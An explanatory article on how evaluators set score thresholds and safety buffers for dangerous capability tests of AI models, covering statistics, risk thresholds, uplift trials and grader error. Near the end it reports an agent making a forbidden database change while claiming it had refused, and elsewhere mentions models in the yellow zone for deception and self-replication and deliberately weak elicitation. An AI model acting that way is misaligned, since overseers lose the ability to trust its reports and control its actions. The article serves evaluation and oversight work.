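# Setting pass, warn and fail thresholds for dangerous capability evaluations

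## What the three verdicts mean and why one line is not enough

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can perform tasks that could contribute to severe harm. Most concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, attacks on computer systems, or AI that acts and does research without human direction. They measure ability, so a model that could plan a break-in to a bank's network has the capability even if it refuses every request to do so.

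Developers run most of these tests themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice from an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, most developers keep the testers separate from the team that builds the model. Automated question sets take days, and closer study of a model near a level of concern can take a couple of weeks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrates the usual timing. The company tested several snapshots of the model during training and made its final judgement on the version it meant to release. Outside assessors play a smaller part. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third Party Assessments* (2025) presents their work as a way to confirm or supplement the developer's own, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock,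 Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that they often get limited access, limited information and little time.

The results matter because developers have tied actions to them. Since late 2023, the large companies have published safety frameworks that name, in advance, capabilities they would consider intolerable without further safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the structure as "if-then": if a model has the capability, then stronger measures follow. It is difficult to establish that a model has the capability because a framework describes it in words, such as significant help for people with basic technical training who want to build a biological weapon, while a test yields a number. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) still listed how to decide that a model has crossed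 such a threshold as an open question.

### From items to a score

An item is one question or task, which a grader marks as a success or a failure. In a harmless invented example, the model reads a bread recipe that calls for dissolving yeast in water at 90 °C, learns that the dough did not rise, and has to find and correct the fault. Under the answer key, an answer scores 1 if it names the water temperature as the cause and gives a replacement between 20 and 45 °C. Any other answer scores 0, including one that names the temperature as the cause but recommends 70 °C.

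Even for this small task, the evaluators should decide before they see any answers how to score one that lists six possible causes with the temperature among them. They also need a rule for refusals, because a refusal earns 0 but doesn't show how well the model understands baking. Several of Anthropic's biology tests of Mythos 5.1 were "prone to refusal-based underperformance", so the company took some scores from an earlier version without the safety training.

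The score is the number of successes, or that number as a share of the items. Some real tests have very few items. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model faces ten targets and must meet five criteria on a target for it to count as a success. Mythos 5.1 succeeded on one of the ten. Another test consists of a single long design task that each model attempts eight times.

The decision depends on the model's true success rate, meaning the share of all tasks of the tested kind that it would solve, and the score only estimates that rate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, calls accuracy on the test questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate precisely, because a different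 draw of questions would have given a different score. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

### The running example

The calculations from here on use one invented evaluation with 60 items. Its danger level is 50%, meaning that a model that would solve at least half of all such tasks counts as dangerous without further safeguards. Its warning level is 30%, set so that a model below it should not reach the danger level before the next test. The levels and any penalties assigned to errors are also invented for illustration and don't come from any developer's policy.

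The 60 items are also independent. For a given true success rate, success on one item makes success on another neither more nor less likely. (Real items often share a fact or a skill, and then 60 of them carry less information than 60 independent ones would.) The score then behaves like the number of heads in 60 tosses of a bent coin that lands heads with probability *p*, the true success rate. The chance of exactly *k* successes in *n* items is

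$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The bracket counts the possible patterns of *k* successes and *n − k* failures, and the part after it is the chance of any one of those patterns. This is called the binomial distribution. The chance of a score of 23 or less is the sum of the results for every score from 0 to 23.

A model at the danger level, with a true success rate of 50%, scores 30 on average and lands between 23 and 37 about 95% of the time. A model at the warning level, with a true success rate of 30%, scores 18 on average and lands between 12 and 25 about as often. These ranges overlap, and a score of 24 is almost equally likely from either model, with a 3.1% chance at the danger level and 2.7% at the warning level. An evaluator who sees a 24 therefore learns almost nothing about which of the two models was tested.

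### One cut-off and two errors

Suppose the evaluators nonetheless draw a single line, so that a model fails if it scores at or above the cut-off and passes if it scores below. They can then make two kinds of error. A missed danger is a pass for a model at or above the danger level. A false alarm is a fail for a model at or below the warning level. Neither verdict counts as an error for a model between the two levels.

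Setting the line at the danger level itself, 30 successes out of 60, works badly because a model exactly at that level scores 29 or less, and so passes, 45% of the time. Manufacturers have the same problem when they approve production lines by sample. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives a formula in which a process whose true quality sits exactly on the approval line has about an even chance of approval. Lowering the cut-off fails more of the models at the danger level, but it also fails more of the models below it.

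| Model fails at this score or above | Missed danger, true success rate 50% | False alarm, true success rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45% | 0.1% |
| 28 | 26% | 0.5% |
| 26 | 12% | 2.0% |
| 24 | 4.6% | 6.3% |
| 22 | 1.4% | 16% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 33% |

No row has small numbers for both missed dangerous models and false alarms. Lowering the cut-off from 24 to 22 means that models scoring 22 or 23 now fail instead of passing. This catches the dangerous models with those scores but also fails the harmless ones. As long as the test has 60 items, moving the cut-off can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

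The table also covers just two true success rates, and the errors change with the rate. With the cut-off at 24, the chance of missing a danger drops from 4.6% for a model with a true success rate of 50% to 0.06% for one at 60%. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) describes the general pattern in factories, where both error probabilities under a fixed cut-off vary with the true level and the sample size. A claim that an evaluation "has a 5% error rate" is therefore incomplete unless it gives the true success rate and the number of items.

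### Three verdicts and two cut-offs

With two cut-offs, evaluators do not have to force a pass or fail decision on scores like 24. They have three verdicts, and each leads to a different action. A pass means danger is ruled out for now, so the developer carries on and tests again at the next scheduled point. A warn means the evidence is inconclusive, so the developer gathers more and holds back any step that would be unsafe if the danger were real. After a fail, the developer treats the capability as dangerous and does not release the model without safeguards that match the danger.

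Suppose, for illustration, that a score of 20 or less is a pass and 27 or more is a fail. A model at the danger level (50%) then passes 0.7% of the time, and a model at the warning level (30%) fails 1.0% of the time. No single cut-off comes near keeping both error rates this low. However, many results are now warns: 18% for the model at the danger level, 23% for the model at the warning level, and 57% for a model halfway between them. A warn must therefore have consequences for the developer. If a developer could release a model after a warn exactly as after a pass, the 18% of warns at the danger level would also count as missed dangers.

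Levels and cut-offs are easy to confuse because both can be written as percentages. The danger level refers to true ability. It rests on a judgement about harm, and it would stay at 50% if the test had 600 items. A cut-off is an observed score on one particular test. In the pair above, the fail cut-off of 27 is 45% of the items, which is below the danger level, and the pass cut-off of 20 is 33%, which is above the warning level. Neither difference is a mistake. Evaluators do need to fix both levels and cut-offs early. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises agreeing on thresholds while designing the test, because disputes at that stage do far less damage than disputes over results.

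Bank supervisors have graded risk models green, yellow and red since the 1990s. In AI, *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposed a "yellow line" below the red one, as an early warning that calls for stricter checks. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the idea with three zones: routine deployment in the green, controlled deployment with stronger safeguards in the yellow, and suspension of development or deployment in the red. Yellow in that scheme means that the model has crossed an early-warning line, whereas a warn, as defined here, describes the evidence. The two often coincide, because a model whose true score is 40% will usually land in the middle range, but a model whose true score is 50% can get the same result from an unlucky draw of items.

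### Ruling a capability out and showing that it is present

Besides chance, there is a second source of error, which affects passes and fails differently. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model that completes a task can do at least that much, but one that fails might have succeeded with better prompts, tools or further training. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a common type of memory flaw in a test called CyberSecEval 2. Another team, Project Naptime, gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

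In the running example, 5% would be 3 successes out of 60, which passes by a wide margin. Adding more items would only have made the estimate of the wrong *p* more precise.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on what a model can do. They allow one exception, for misuse by people. If the evaluators are better than any likely attacker at drawing out a dangerous capability, for instance because they can use a version of the model without safety training, their failure to find it is some evidence that attackers would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this condition. When an evaluation does meet it, a pass means that attackers no more skilled than the evaluators cannot draw out the capability with the methods available at the time.

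Evaluators also cannot ask anyone to build a real weapon, so they use proxies, which are safer tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) cautions that results on proxies do not always predict results in the real setting. It suggests first testing whether a proxy predicts results on similar tasks, for example by requiring an out-of-sample R² above 0.25. That bar is modest, because it leaves up to three quarters of the variation unexplained.

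Still, a proxy can be quite good at ruling out a dangerous capability, even if it cannot confirm one. Suppose it tests a skill that an attacker needs and does not already have. If the model lacks the skill even after a serious effort to elicit it, the model cannot get the attacker past that step. If the model has the skill, the question remains open, because the attacker still needs everything else the attack requires. An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used this logic. To rule out that a model had crossed the threshold for autonomous AI research, the company would accept evidence that the model had not reached an easier milestone on the way there.

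In the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, one test asked the model to design RNA sequences. Anthropic describes this test as an early indicator, "necessary but insufficient", of the ability to design novel biological sequences. A poor result would have been strong evidence for a pass. The model scored above the 75th percentile of 57 human participants, but this did not lead to a fail. Expert testers had found its original ideas weak and its strategic judgement poor, so Anthropic judged that it could not replace the rare specialists needed for novel weapons.

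Ruling out a threat because a model lacks a skill depends on the claim that the threat requires that skill. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that a model that fails at inventing new biological threats may still help an attacker in ways nobody tested, and that attackers could combine two models with complementary abilities.

If a high proxy score cannot show that the danger is present, a fail has to mean deciding to act as if it is. Anthropic did this for the lesser capability of helping novices make known weapons. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks where the company had set its line at 0.80. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether the model passed the threshold, and applied the safeguards anyway. Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic also treated that model as having the lesser capability but not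 the greater one. In a test of running covert influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range associated with the company's threshold, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to have hit its ceiling and its targets were simulated people.

Ceilings are a growing problem for passes in particular, because a proxy that every new model solves can no longer rule anything out. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged on the update page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research. By September the company had stopped running its automated tests for that capability on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them. It based its judgement mainly on how the model performed in its researchers' daily work.

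## Fixing the danger level and the warning level below it

The running example assumes a danger level of 50% and a warning level of 30%, but real evaluators have to choose these numbers and defend them. The argument for a danger level starts with how much harm a society or a company will tolerate, rather than with a test.

### From tolerable risk to a number on a test

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, separate two kinds of limit. A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be, for example how far a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. A capability threshold describes what a model can do at the point where its developer must add safeguards. Evaluators also need an indicator threshold, which is the number on a particular test that stands in for the capability. The 50% in the running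 example is an indicator threshold. (Regulators also use compute thresholds, such as the 10²⁵ training operations in the EU's AI Act. Koessler and colleagues would use these only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.)

Regulators of older technologies often start by deciding how much risk is acceptable. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries use two limits like these, and between them the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

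For AI, Koessler and colleagues propose setting the risk threshold first, then building a risk model that maps how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and then looking for the level of ability at which the estimated risk crosses the threshold. They don't give a numerical example, but an invented one shows what these steps require.

Suppose a government will tolerate one extra successful attack on a bank's network every 25 years because of a model's release, or 0.04 a year. Ten groups a year would try with the model's help. The attack includes one step that the 60-item test covers, which a group manages unaided 10% of the time, and several other steps, which it completes 1% of the time. With the model, the group gets through the tested step as often as the model solves the items. If that success rate is *p*, the danger level is the *p* at which

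$$10 \times (p - 0.10) \times 0.01 = 0.04$$

which gives *p* = 50%.

The answer is very sensitive to the inputs. The danger level falls to 30% if groups complete the other steps 2% of the time instead of 1%, and rises to 90% if they complete them 0.5% of the time. Nobody knows that success rate to within a factor of two, so the calculation cannot determine the danger level. It is still useful, because anyone who thinks 50% is wrong can point to the input they would change.

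### For and against starting from risk

Koessler and colleagues argue for risk thresholds mainly because society cares about harm, and capability is only a proxy for it. A developer that sets capability thresholds without estimating risk may restrict a harmless ability or, without noticing, accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Measuring risks in a common unit such as expected deaths makes that inconsistency visible, although they admit that risk estimates alone would do this. A risk threshold also obliges the developer to act on its estimates and leaves it free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

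Their remaining argument is that a company that has already built a model has strong incentives to find its risk acceptable, so it should decide beforehand what level of risk is acceptable. But they concede that the company could then be tempted to underestimate the risk instead. That would be easy with inputs as uncertain as those above. One remedy they suggest is to have different assessors estimate different stages of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the total.

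The most serious objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents, and companies know their models while governments hold the intelligence on attackers. A general-purpose technology also has more uses than anyone can list. There is also no agreement on how much risk to tolerate. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable annual probability varies between industries and countries from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

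Even an agreed risk limit means little until someone defines the period and the hazards it covers. A company that counts only harm within 12 months of release, to fit its business year, would leave out a biological weapons project that takes several years. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards of a rocket launch, and later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total allowed rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but a company that applied the new limit to each hazard separately would have accepted up to three times the permitted risk.

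Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. That seems right for now. Developers should not base a release decision solely on a risk model that can put the danger level anywhere from 30% to 90%, but without a risk model they have no reason to set it at 50% rather than 80%. Under the scoring criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), companies should follow a structured process for modelling risk, and do more modelling whenever testers who probe a model freely find a new route to harm.

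### Baselines, uplift and panels

The last step, turning a described capability into a number, requires evidence about people as well as models. Evaluators often set an expert baseline by giving the test to specialists and using their score as the threshold. This assumes that a model that scores like an expert on the test can help an attacker as an expert would.

The assumption can fail badly, because a model can evidently outscore experts on a multiple-choice test without being dangerous. WMDP-Biology, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biological knowledge, has an expert baseline of 60.5%, set by two specialists who worked without outside resources for up to a week. Every model in the 2025 study by Shanghai AI Lab beat that baseline, including the small Qwen-2.5-7b at 73.5%. But the lab also cites earlier studies in which a range of models gave people no significant advantage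 over the internet alone, even though GPT-4 could answer 60–75% of the WMDP questions.

A novice baseline is more cautious. It marks roughly where a model starts to know more than the people it might help, assuming that untrained people gain little from an assistant that does worse than they do. It would usually be far too low as a danger level, but a score below it can support a pass.

Some baselines use working time instead of scores. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 could speed up the training of a small language model. It set the threshold at a fourfold speed-up, which it equated with four to eight hours of expert work. The model achieved about 16.5-fold, so that threshold no longer distinguishes between new models. The same model solved 21 of 45 hard software problems in another test, below the threshold of half.

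Measured uplift is closer to the quantity used in the risk calculation. Researchers randomly give some participants the model and others only ordinary resources, then compare the groups' results. In a 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic asked participants to draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with the model scored 63% on average and those with only the internet scored 25%, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic decided that it could not rule out the dangerous capability. The method assumes that the participants resemble the attackers of concern and that success at the task carries over to a real attack, although a written plan is still far from a weapon. Such trials also take more time and money than an automated test, so developers can't repeat them for every version.

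A ratio alone doesn't show how much harm to expect. Raising a success rate from 0.1% to 0.25% is also a 2.5-fold uplift, but it adds only 0.15 percentage points. Koessler and colleagues therefore want the increase reported in absolute terms. They also point out that evaluators choose the control group. If its members may use competitors' current models, each new release can seem to add little, and every company can excuse its own model by pointing to the others.

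Educational testers have another method, the Angoff method, which needs no test-takers. A panel of specialists first agrees on a description of the borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass. Each panellist then estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each item correctly. The sum of these probabilities is the score that the panellist expects from the candidate, and the panel averages the sums.

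For a dangerous capability evaluation, the borderline candidate would be a model just capable enough to exceed the tolerable risk. Suppose a panellist thinks such a model would have a 0.8 probability of solving each of 20 items, 0.5 for each of another 20 and 0.2 for each of the hardest 20. The expected score is 16 + 10 + 4 = 30 out of 60, so the danger level is 50%. Exam boards often use this result directly as the pass mark, but here it sets only the danger level, not the cut-off.

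The method depends on the panel's ability to imagine the borderline candidate. This is harder for dangerous models than for students, because teachers have met hundreds of borderline students and nobody has met a borderline dangerous model. Students who solve the hard questions also tend to solve the easy ones, but a model may solve hard questions and fail easy ones, reaching 30 through a combination the panel never considered. Disagreement between panellists is also informative. If their sums range from 24 to 36, the danger level lies somewhere between 40% and 60%, which an average of 50% would hide.

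Uplift trials deserve the most weight when a developer can afford them, since they measure how much a model improves people's performance. The developer can then use panels and baselines to translate the result into a threshold on a cheaper test that it can run more often.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines

Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 study of 18 models and seven kinds of risk is one of the fullest attempts to set numerical early-warning lines. For each risk, the researchers described the setting in which someone would use the model, the source of the threat and the abilities the threat would require. Red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines mark concrete threat scenarios that could lead to them. *Towards AI-45° Law* reserves red lines for irreversible and catastrophic outcomes and would require only basic testing of models that stay below the yellow line.

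The lab states most of its lines as "safety scores", which fall as a model gets better at dangerous tasks. On CyBench, a set of 40 professional hacking exercises, the safety score is one minus the share solved. A model therefore reaches the yellow line of 0.6 when it solves 40% of the exercises, or 16 of them. The lab's line on PACEbench, a set of 15 simulated attacks, is a score of 0.5. The table converts the cyber and laboratory lines back into success rates.

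| Test | Yellow line | How the lab chose it | Results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBench | 40% solved | From its own test results | Best model 25% |
| PACEbench | Score of 0.50 | From its own test results | Best model 0.417 |
| Troubleshooting of laboratory protocols | 58.7% average accuracy | Expert scores | Best model 55% |
| Hazardous biological knowledge | Safety score of 55% | One expert score and three chosen values | Most models crossed |
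| Hazardous chemical knowledge | Safety score of 51.3% | One expert score and four chosen values | Most models crossed |

The two cyber thresholds have the weakest justification. The lab based its proposal on test results rather than an estimate of harm, and both thresholds are above the best score of any model it had tested. They can therefore flag unusual progress, but their placement gives no reason to think that danger begins near those scores.

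A weighted score also makes it hard to tell what a model at the PACEbench threshold can do. In 2025, attacks on single known vulnerabilities counted for 30% of the score, attacks on networks with several machines for 20%, a full chain of linked attacks for 20% and getting past firewalls for 30%. A model could reach 0.5 by solving everything in only the first two groups or everything in only the last two, which would show a different and arguably more worrying ability.

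The line for laboratory protocols has a clearer origin. Experts scored 38.4% on a test of finding the critical mistake in a biological procedure and 79.0% on a test of fixing a procedure that went wrong. The lab averaged their error rates and set the line at the resulting safety score of 41.3%. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the experts on the first test with 45.1% but scored 14.2 points below them on the second, so its average stayed on the green side of the line. If finding the mistake is what holds an attacker back, the average hides the fact that o4-mini outperformed the experts on the skill that matters.

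The thresholds for hazardous knowledge combine measures of ability with refusal rates. For biology, the lab set a threshold of 55% by averaging four numbers: the error rate of experts on WMDP-Biology, a 20% error rate on predicting which proteins are toxic, and 80% refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests. The lab chose the 20% and 80% figures itself, as preliminary values. Applying the same formula to the published results gives about 35% for Qwen-2.5-7b, 49% for o4-mini and 57% for Claude Sonnet 4. Only Claude Sonnet 4 is above the threshold, which is the safe side, because it refuses more often, even though it scored 83% on WMDP-Biology, well above Qwen's 73.5%.

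Such an average may describe how a model behaves for an ordinary user, but it is a poor danger level for a capability. Refusals don't stop a person who can get around them, and anyone who downloads an open model can try to train them away. Ability and refusal therefore need separate thresholds.

Shanghai AI Lab reported that no model crossed a red line and none crossed the yellow lines for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion. A few reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were in the yellow zone for self-replication and for deception. For biological and chemical risks, the lab could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and it wanted detailed threat modelling before saying more.

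The lab also hedged its cyber result. Every model scored on the safe side, but the lab did not rule out that leading models had crossed the yellow lines, and it recommended extra precautions for models near them. Its tests did not push the models to their full ability. On CyBench, each model got one run at each exercise, with at most 30 messages and three answers.

The lab set no numerical red line for cyberattacks. It described the red line as the capacity to cause real-world destruction, judged current tests too unrealistic to measure that, and wanted security experts to make the final decision. This is reasonable, but without a red line on the same scale, nobody can say whether the yellow line of 40% on CyBench gives enough warning.

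The Shanghai AI Lab update of February 2026 shows that a threshold can lose its meaning when the benchmark changes. The lab enlarged PACEbench to 32 environments and changed the weights. The best score was 0.335, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, against 0.417 for the best model of 2025, but this does not mean that models got worse. A model that solved all the single vulnerabilities and got past all the firewalls, but did nothing else, would have scored 0.6 under the old weights, above the yellow line, and would score 0.4 under the new ones, below it. The cyber chapter of the update gives no new yellow line, and a developer should not carry the old one over.

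According to the text of the same chapter, no model got past any of the three firewalls, but the results table shows three models getting past one each. This discrepancy matters because the test is so small that one success adds 0.067 to a model's score, a fifth of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total. The results also cover only models available by the end of January 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

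### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, commit to defining tiers for each systemic risk. They must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may add other measures such as estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the company's model has reached, which rules out a scale on which every current model is already at the top.

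Signatories must also include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for later improvements in the model's abilities, tests that did not bring out its full ability, and safeguards that might fail. The Code sets no formula or minimum size for the margin, but signatories must justify their choice. The Code also calls for a "state-of-the-art" framework, defined as work "that goes beyond best practice" in a passage quoted in the annotated model framework from METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Under METR's framework, the developer compares its risk results with the tiers and then judges the safeguards against the measured level of risk.

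The gap between a warning level and a danger level consists of two of the Code's three allowances, those for progress and for weak elicitation. The third, for failing safeguards, is separate because safeguard failures don't change what the model can do.

### Placing the warning level

A developer that tests every three months needs to know at each test whether a model could reach the danger level before the next one. The safety buffer between the warning level and the danger level is therefore the rate of progress times the interval between tests, plus an allowance for weak elicitation.

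Percentages are an awkward scale for progress, since a model at 95% cannot gain another ten points. Statisticians often use log-odds instead, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and lower rates have negative log-odds. A gain of 0.9 takes a model from 5% to 11%, from 29% to 50%, or from 71% to 86%. If *d* is the danger level, *w* the warning level, *r* the monthly gain in log-odds, *t* the months between tests and *g* the elicitation allowance, then

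$$\ln\frac{w}{1-w} = \ln\frac{d}{1-d} - (r\,t + g)$$

Suppose log-odds rise by 0.3 a month and tests come every three months. The buffer is then 0.9, so the warning level has log-odds of −0.9, which is a success rate of 29% (rounded to 30% in the running example).

If the evaluators' prompts and tools are weaker than the best available by 0.4 in log-odds, a model that could solve 50% of the tasks with the best ones appears to solve 40%. The buffer then grows to 1.3 and the warning level drops to 21%. The danger level needs the same correction, which makes it 40% when measured with the weaker tools.

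| Months between tests | Warning level, full elicitation | Warning level, elicitation gap of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 33% |
| 3 | 29% | 21% |
| 6 | 14% | 10% |

Doubling the rate of progress has the same effect as doubling the interval, so a developer that tests every three months needs the six-month row if its models improve twice as fast as expected. The interval should also include the time needed to reach a verdict and put safeguards in place. If that takes a month, *t* is 4 and the warning level is 23% even with full elicitation.

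The developer has to estimate the rate of progress from past models, and such estimates are rough. In Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 results, DeepSeek's V3 from March solved 10% of CyBench and its R1 from May solved 25%. That is a gain of 1.1 in log-odds over two months, or more than 0.5 a month. But the two models solved only 4 and 10 exercises. R1 is also a reasoning model and V3 is not, so part of the gain comes from a change of method that may not repeat.

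The allowance for elicitation is even harder to choose. In the same study, turning on Qwen-3-32b's reasoning mode raised its CyBench score from 5% to 17.5%, a gain of 1.4 in log-odds and more than three times the allowance of 0.4. The better software that Project Naptime gave GPT-4 Turbo raised its log-odds by 3.8. If the allowance had to cover a gap that large, with tests every three months, the warning level would be about 0.9%, or half an item out of 60. A buffer can cover modest shortcomings in elicitation, but if they may be large, the evaluators have to improve the elicitation itself.

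Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, defined its buffer in terms of effective compute, meaning training computation adjusted for better algorithms. The company promised to test whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It set the buffer at sixfold, so that the tests would raise an alarm at one sixth of the effective compute of the dangerous model. Because the buffer was 1.5 times the testing interval, training could continue while the tests ran. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The scheme was easy to check, but it assumed that a fixed multiple of compute produces a predictable gain in ability. Progress since then has come partly from tools and longer reasoning, which can raise ability without further training.

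Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. The company sets an alert threshold on its tests below each level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but the company judged that it had not reached the critical level. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. This is the right use of a warning level, because more frequent testing reduces the buffer needed between the alert threshold and the critical level.

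### When the warning comes late

The formula assumes that a test detects a crossing as soon as it happens. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a theoretical model of what happens when it does not. The model places danger on a single scale, which AI systems move up over time. The tests' sensitivity at each point on the scale is the rate at which they detect that a system has reached that point. The evaluators' estimate is the highest danger that any test has detected, so it can be too low but never too high.

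If the sensitivity is constant at *k*, the chance that the tests still haven't noticed a crossing once systems have moved a distance *x* past the threshold is

$$e^{-k x}$$

The chance that a crossing is still undetected after danger has risen five more units is 8% with a sensitivity of 0.5 and practically zero with a sensitivity of 2. In an illustration by Bova and colleagues, where systems climb one unit per time step, the average delay is 0.5 steps at a high sensitivity and 1.5 steps at a quarter of that sensitivity. These averages include only the crossings that the tests eventually detect.

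Detection gets much worse when there are no harder tests. Bova and colleagues represented this by setting the threshold at 5 on a scale of 10 and reducing the tests' sensitivity to 0.1 above 6. The chance of never noticing that the threshold had been crossed was then about 10% for the more sensitive tests and 40% for the less sensitive ones. If the threshold lies beyond the well-tested range, the chance is over 80% for both.

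These numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues could not estimate the sensitivity of real evaluations, and they assumed there were no false alarms to keep the mathematics simple. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact values, and the buffer needs an extra term to allow for it. If detection in the running example lagged by half a testing interval, the developer would need to widen the buffer by another 0.45 in log-odds, which would lower the warning level from 29% to 21% before any allowance for elicitation.

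The model also affects which items evaluators should write. Evaluators who test only around a distant danger level can't see models approaching it, and may mistake the lack of warning for a sign of safety. If they write tests only for what current models can nearly do, they fall behind when progress speeds up. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between the two kinds of test. For a 60-item test with levels at 30% and 50%, that means including items that today's models fail and that a model well past the danger level would still find hard.

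## How far the score of a small test can be trusted

A model's score differs from its true success rate because of random error and bias. Random error varies each time the evaluators repeat the whole test, because they draw different items, the model doesn't always answer an item the same way, and graders disagree about some of the answers. Bias pushes the score in the same direction every time.

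Adding items reduces only the random error. Suppose weak elicitation again makes a model solve 40% of the tasks instead of 50%. With 60 items, it will usually solve between 17 and 31, and a correctly calculated margin of error will often include 50%. With 6,000 items, its score will be within about one percentage point of 40%, and the margin of error will exclude the 50% it could solve with better elicitation.

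### Where bias comes from

Weak elicitation, accidental or deliberate, makes scores too low. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave leading models large computing budgets on tests of cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics and other work. It found that tests with a fixed budget can systematically underestimate what models can do, especially newer ones. If the shortfall grows with each generation, a developer that keeps the same budget for every model will also underestimate the rate of progress and set its safety buffer too narrow. In March 2026 AISI reported the same problem for cyberattack tests, where raising the limit on how much text a model could process increased the estimated length of task it could handle.

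Leaked items usually raise the score, because a model that saw the answers in training can repeat them, and this mostly causes false alarms. A test that is a poor proxy for the real danger can score a model too high or too low. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that a clean result on one set of prompts puts no limit on the harm from a different set unless something links the two. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real ones. Because most real users aren't attackers, this comparison doesn't show how much the test prompts differ from real attacks.

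### Errors by the grader

Graders can add both random error and bias. If two careful experts disagree about borderline answers in no particular direction, the disagreement is random and averages out over many items. A grader that is too strict or too lenient biases the score.

Developers often use a language model as the grader. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe such a grader by two numbers: its sensitivity *a*, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity *b*, the share of incorrect answers it rejects. A model with true success rate *p* then gets an average score of

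$$s = a\,p + (1-b)(1-p)$$

Suppose a strict grader accepts 70% of correct answers and rejects 98% of incorrect ones. A model whose true accuracy is 50%, the danger level, then scores 36% on average, or about 22 items out of 60. If a model passes by scoring 20 or below, this one would pass nearly 40% of the time, compared with 0.7% under a perfect grader.

If the evaluators know *a* and *b*, they can turn the formula round:

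$$p = \frac{s + b - 1}{a + b - 1}$$

With these numbers, a score of 36% becomes 50% again. But the margin of error widens, because dividing by 0.68 also increases the random error by about half. The evaluators also have to estimate *a* and *b* from answers that people have marked. In one illustration by Lee and colleagues, with a much more lenient grader, an interval narrower than ten points required about 200 such answers, even with unlimited test items.

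The correction can also go badly wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured *a* + *b* − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from one model and only 0.09 on answers from another. Evaluators who calibrate a grader on one model and reuse the result for the next can therefore introduce a new bias. In Fiedler's biology case, such reuse led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better.

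A grader may also look at the wrong evidence. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave AI agents access to simulated company databases and checked the databases after every run. On a task where the agent should have waited for approval, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs while saying it had refused. A grader who read only the transcripts would have marked all 12 as refusals.

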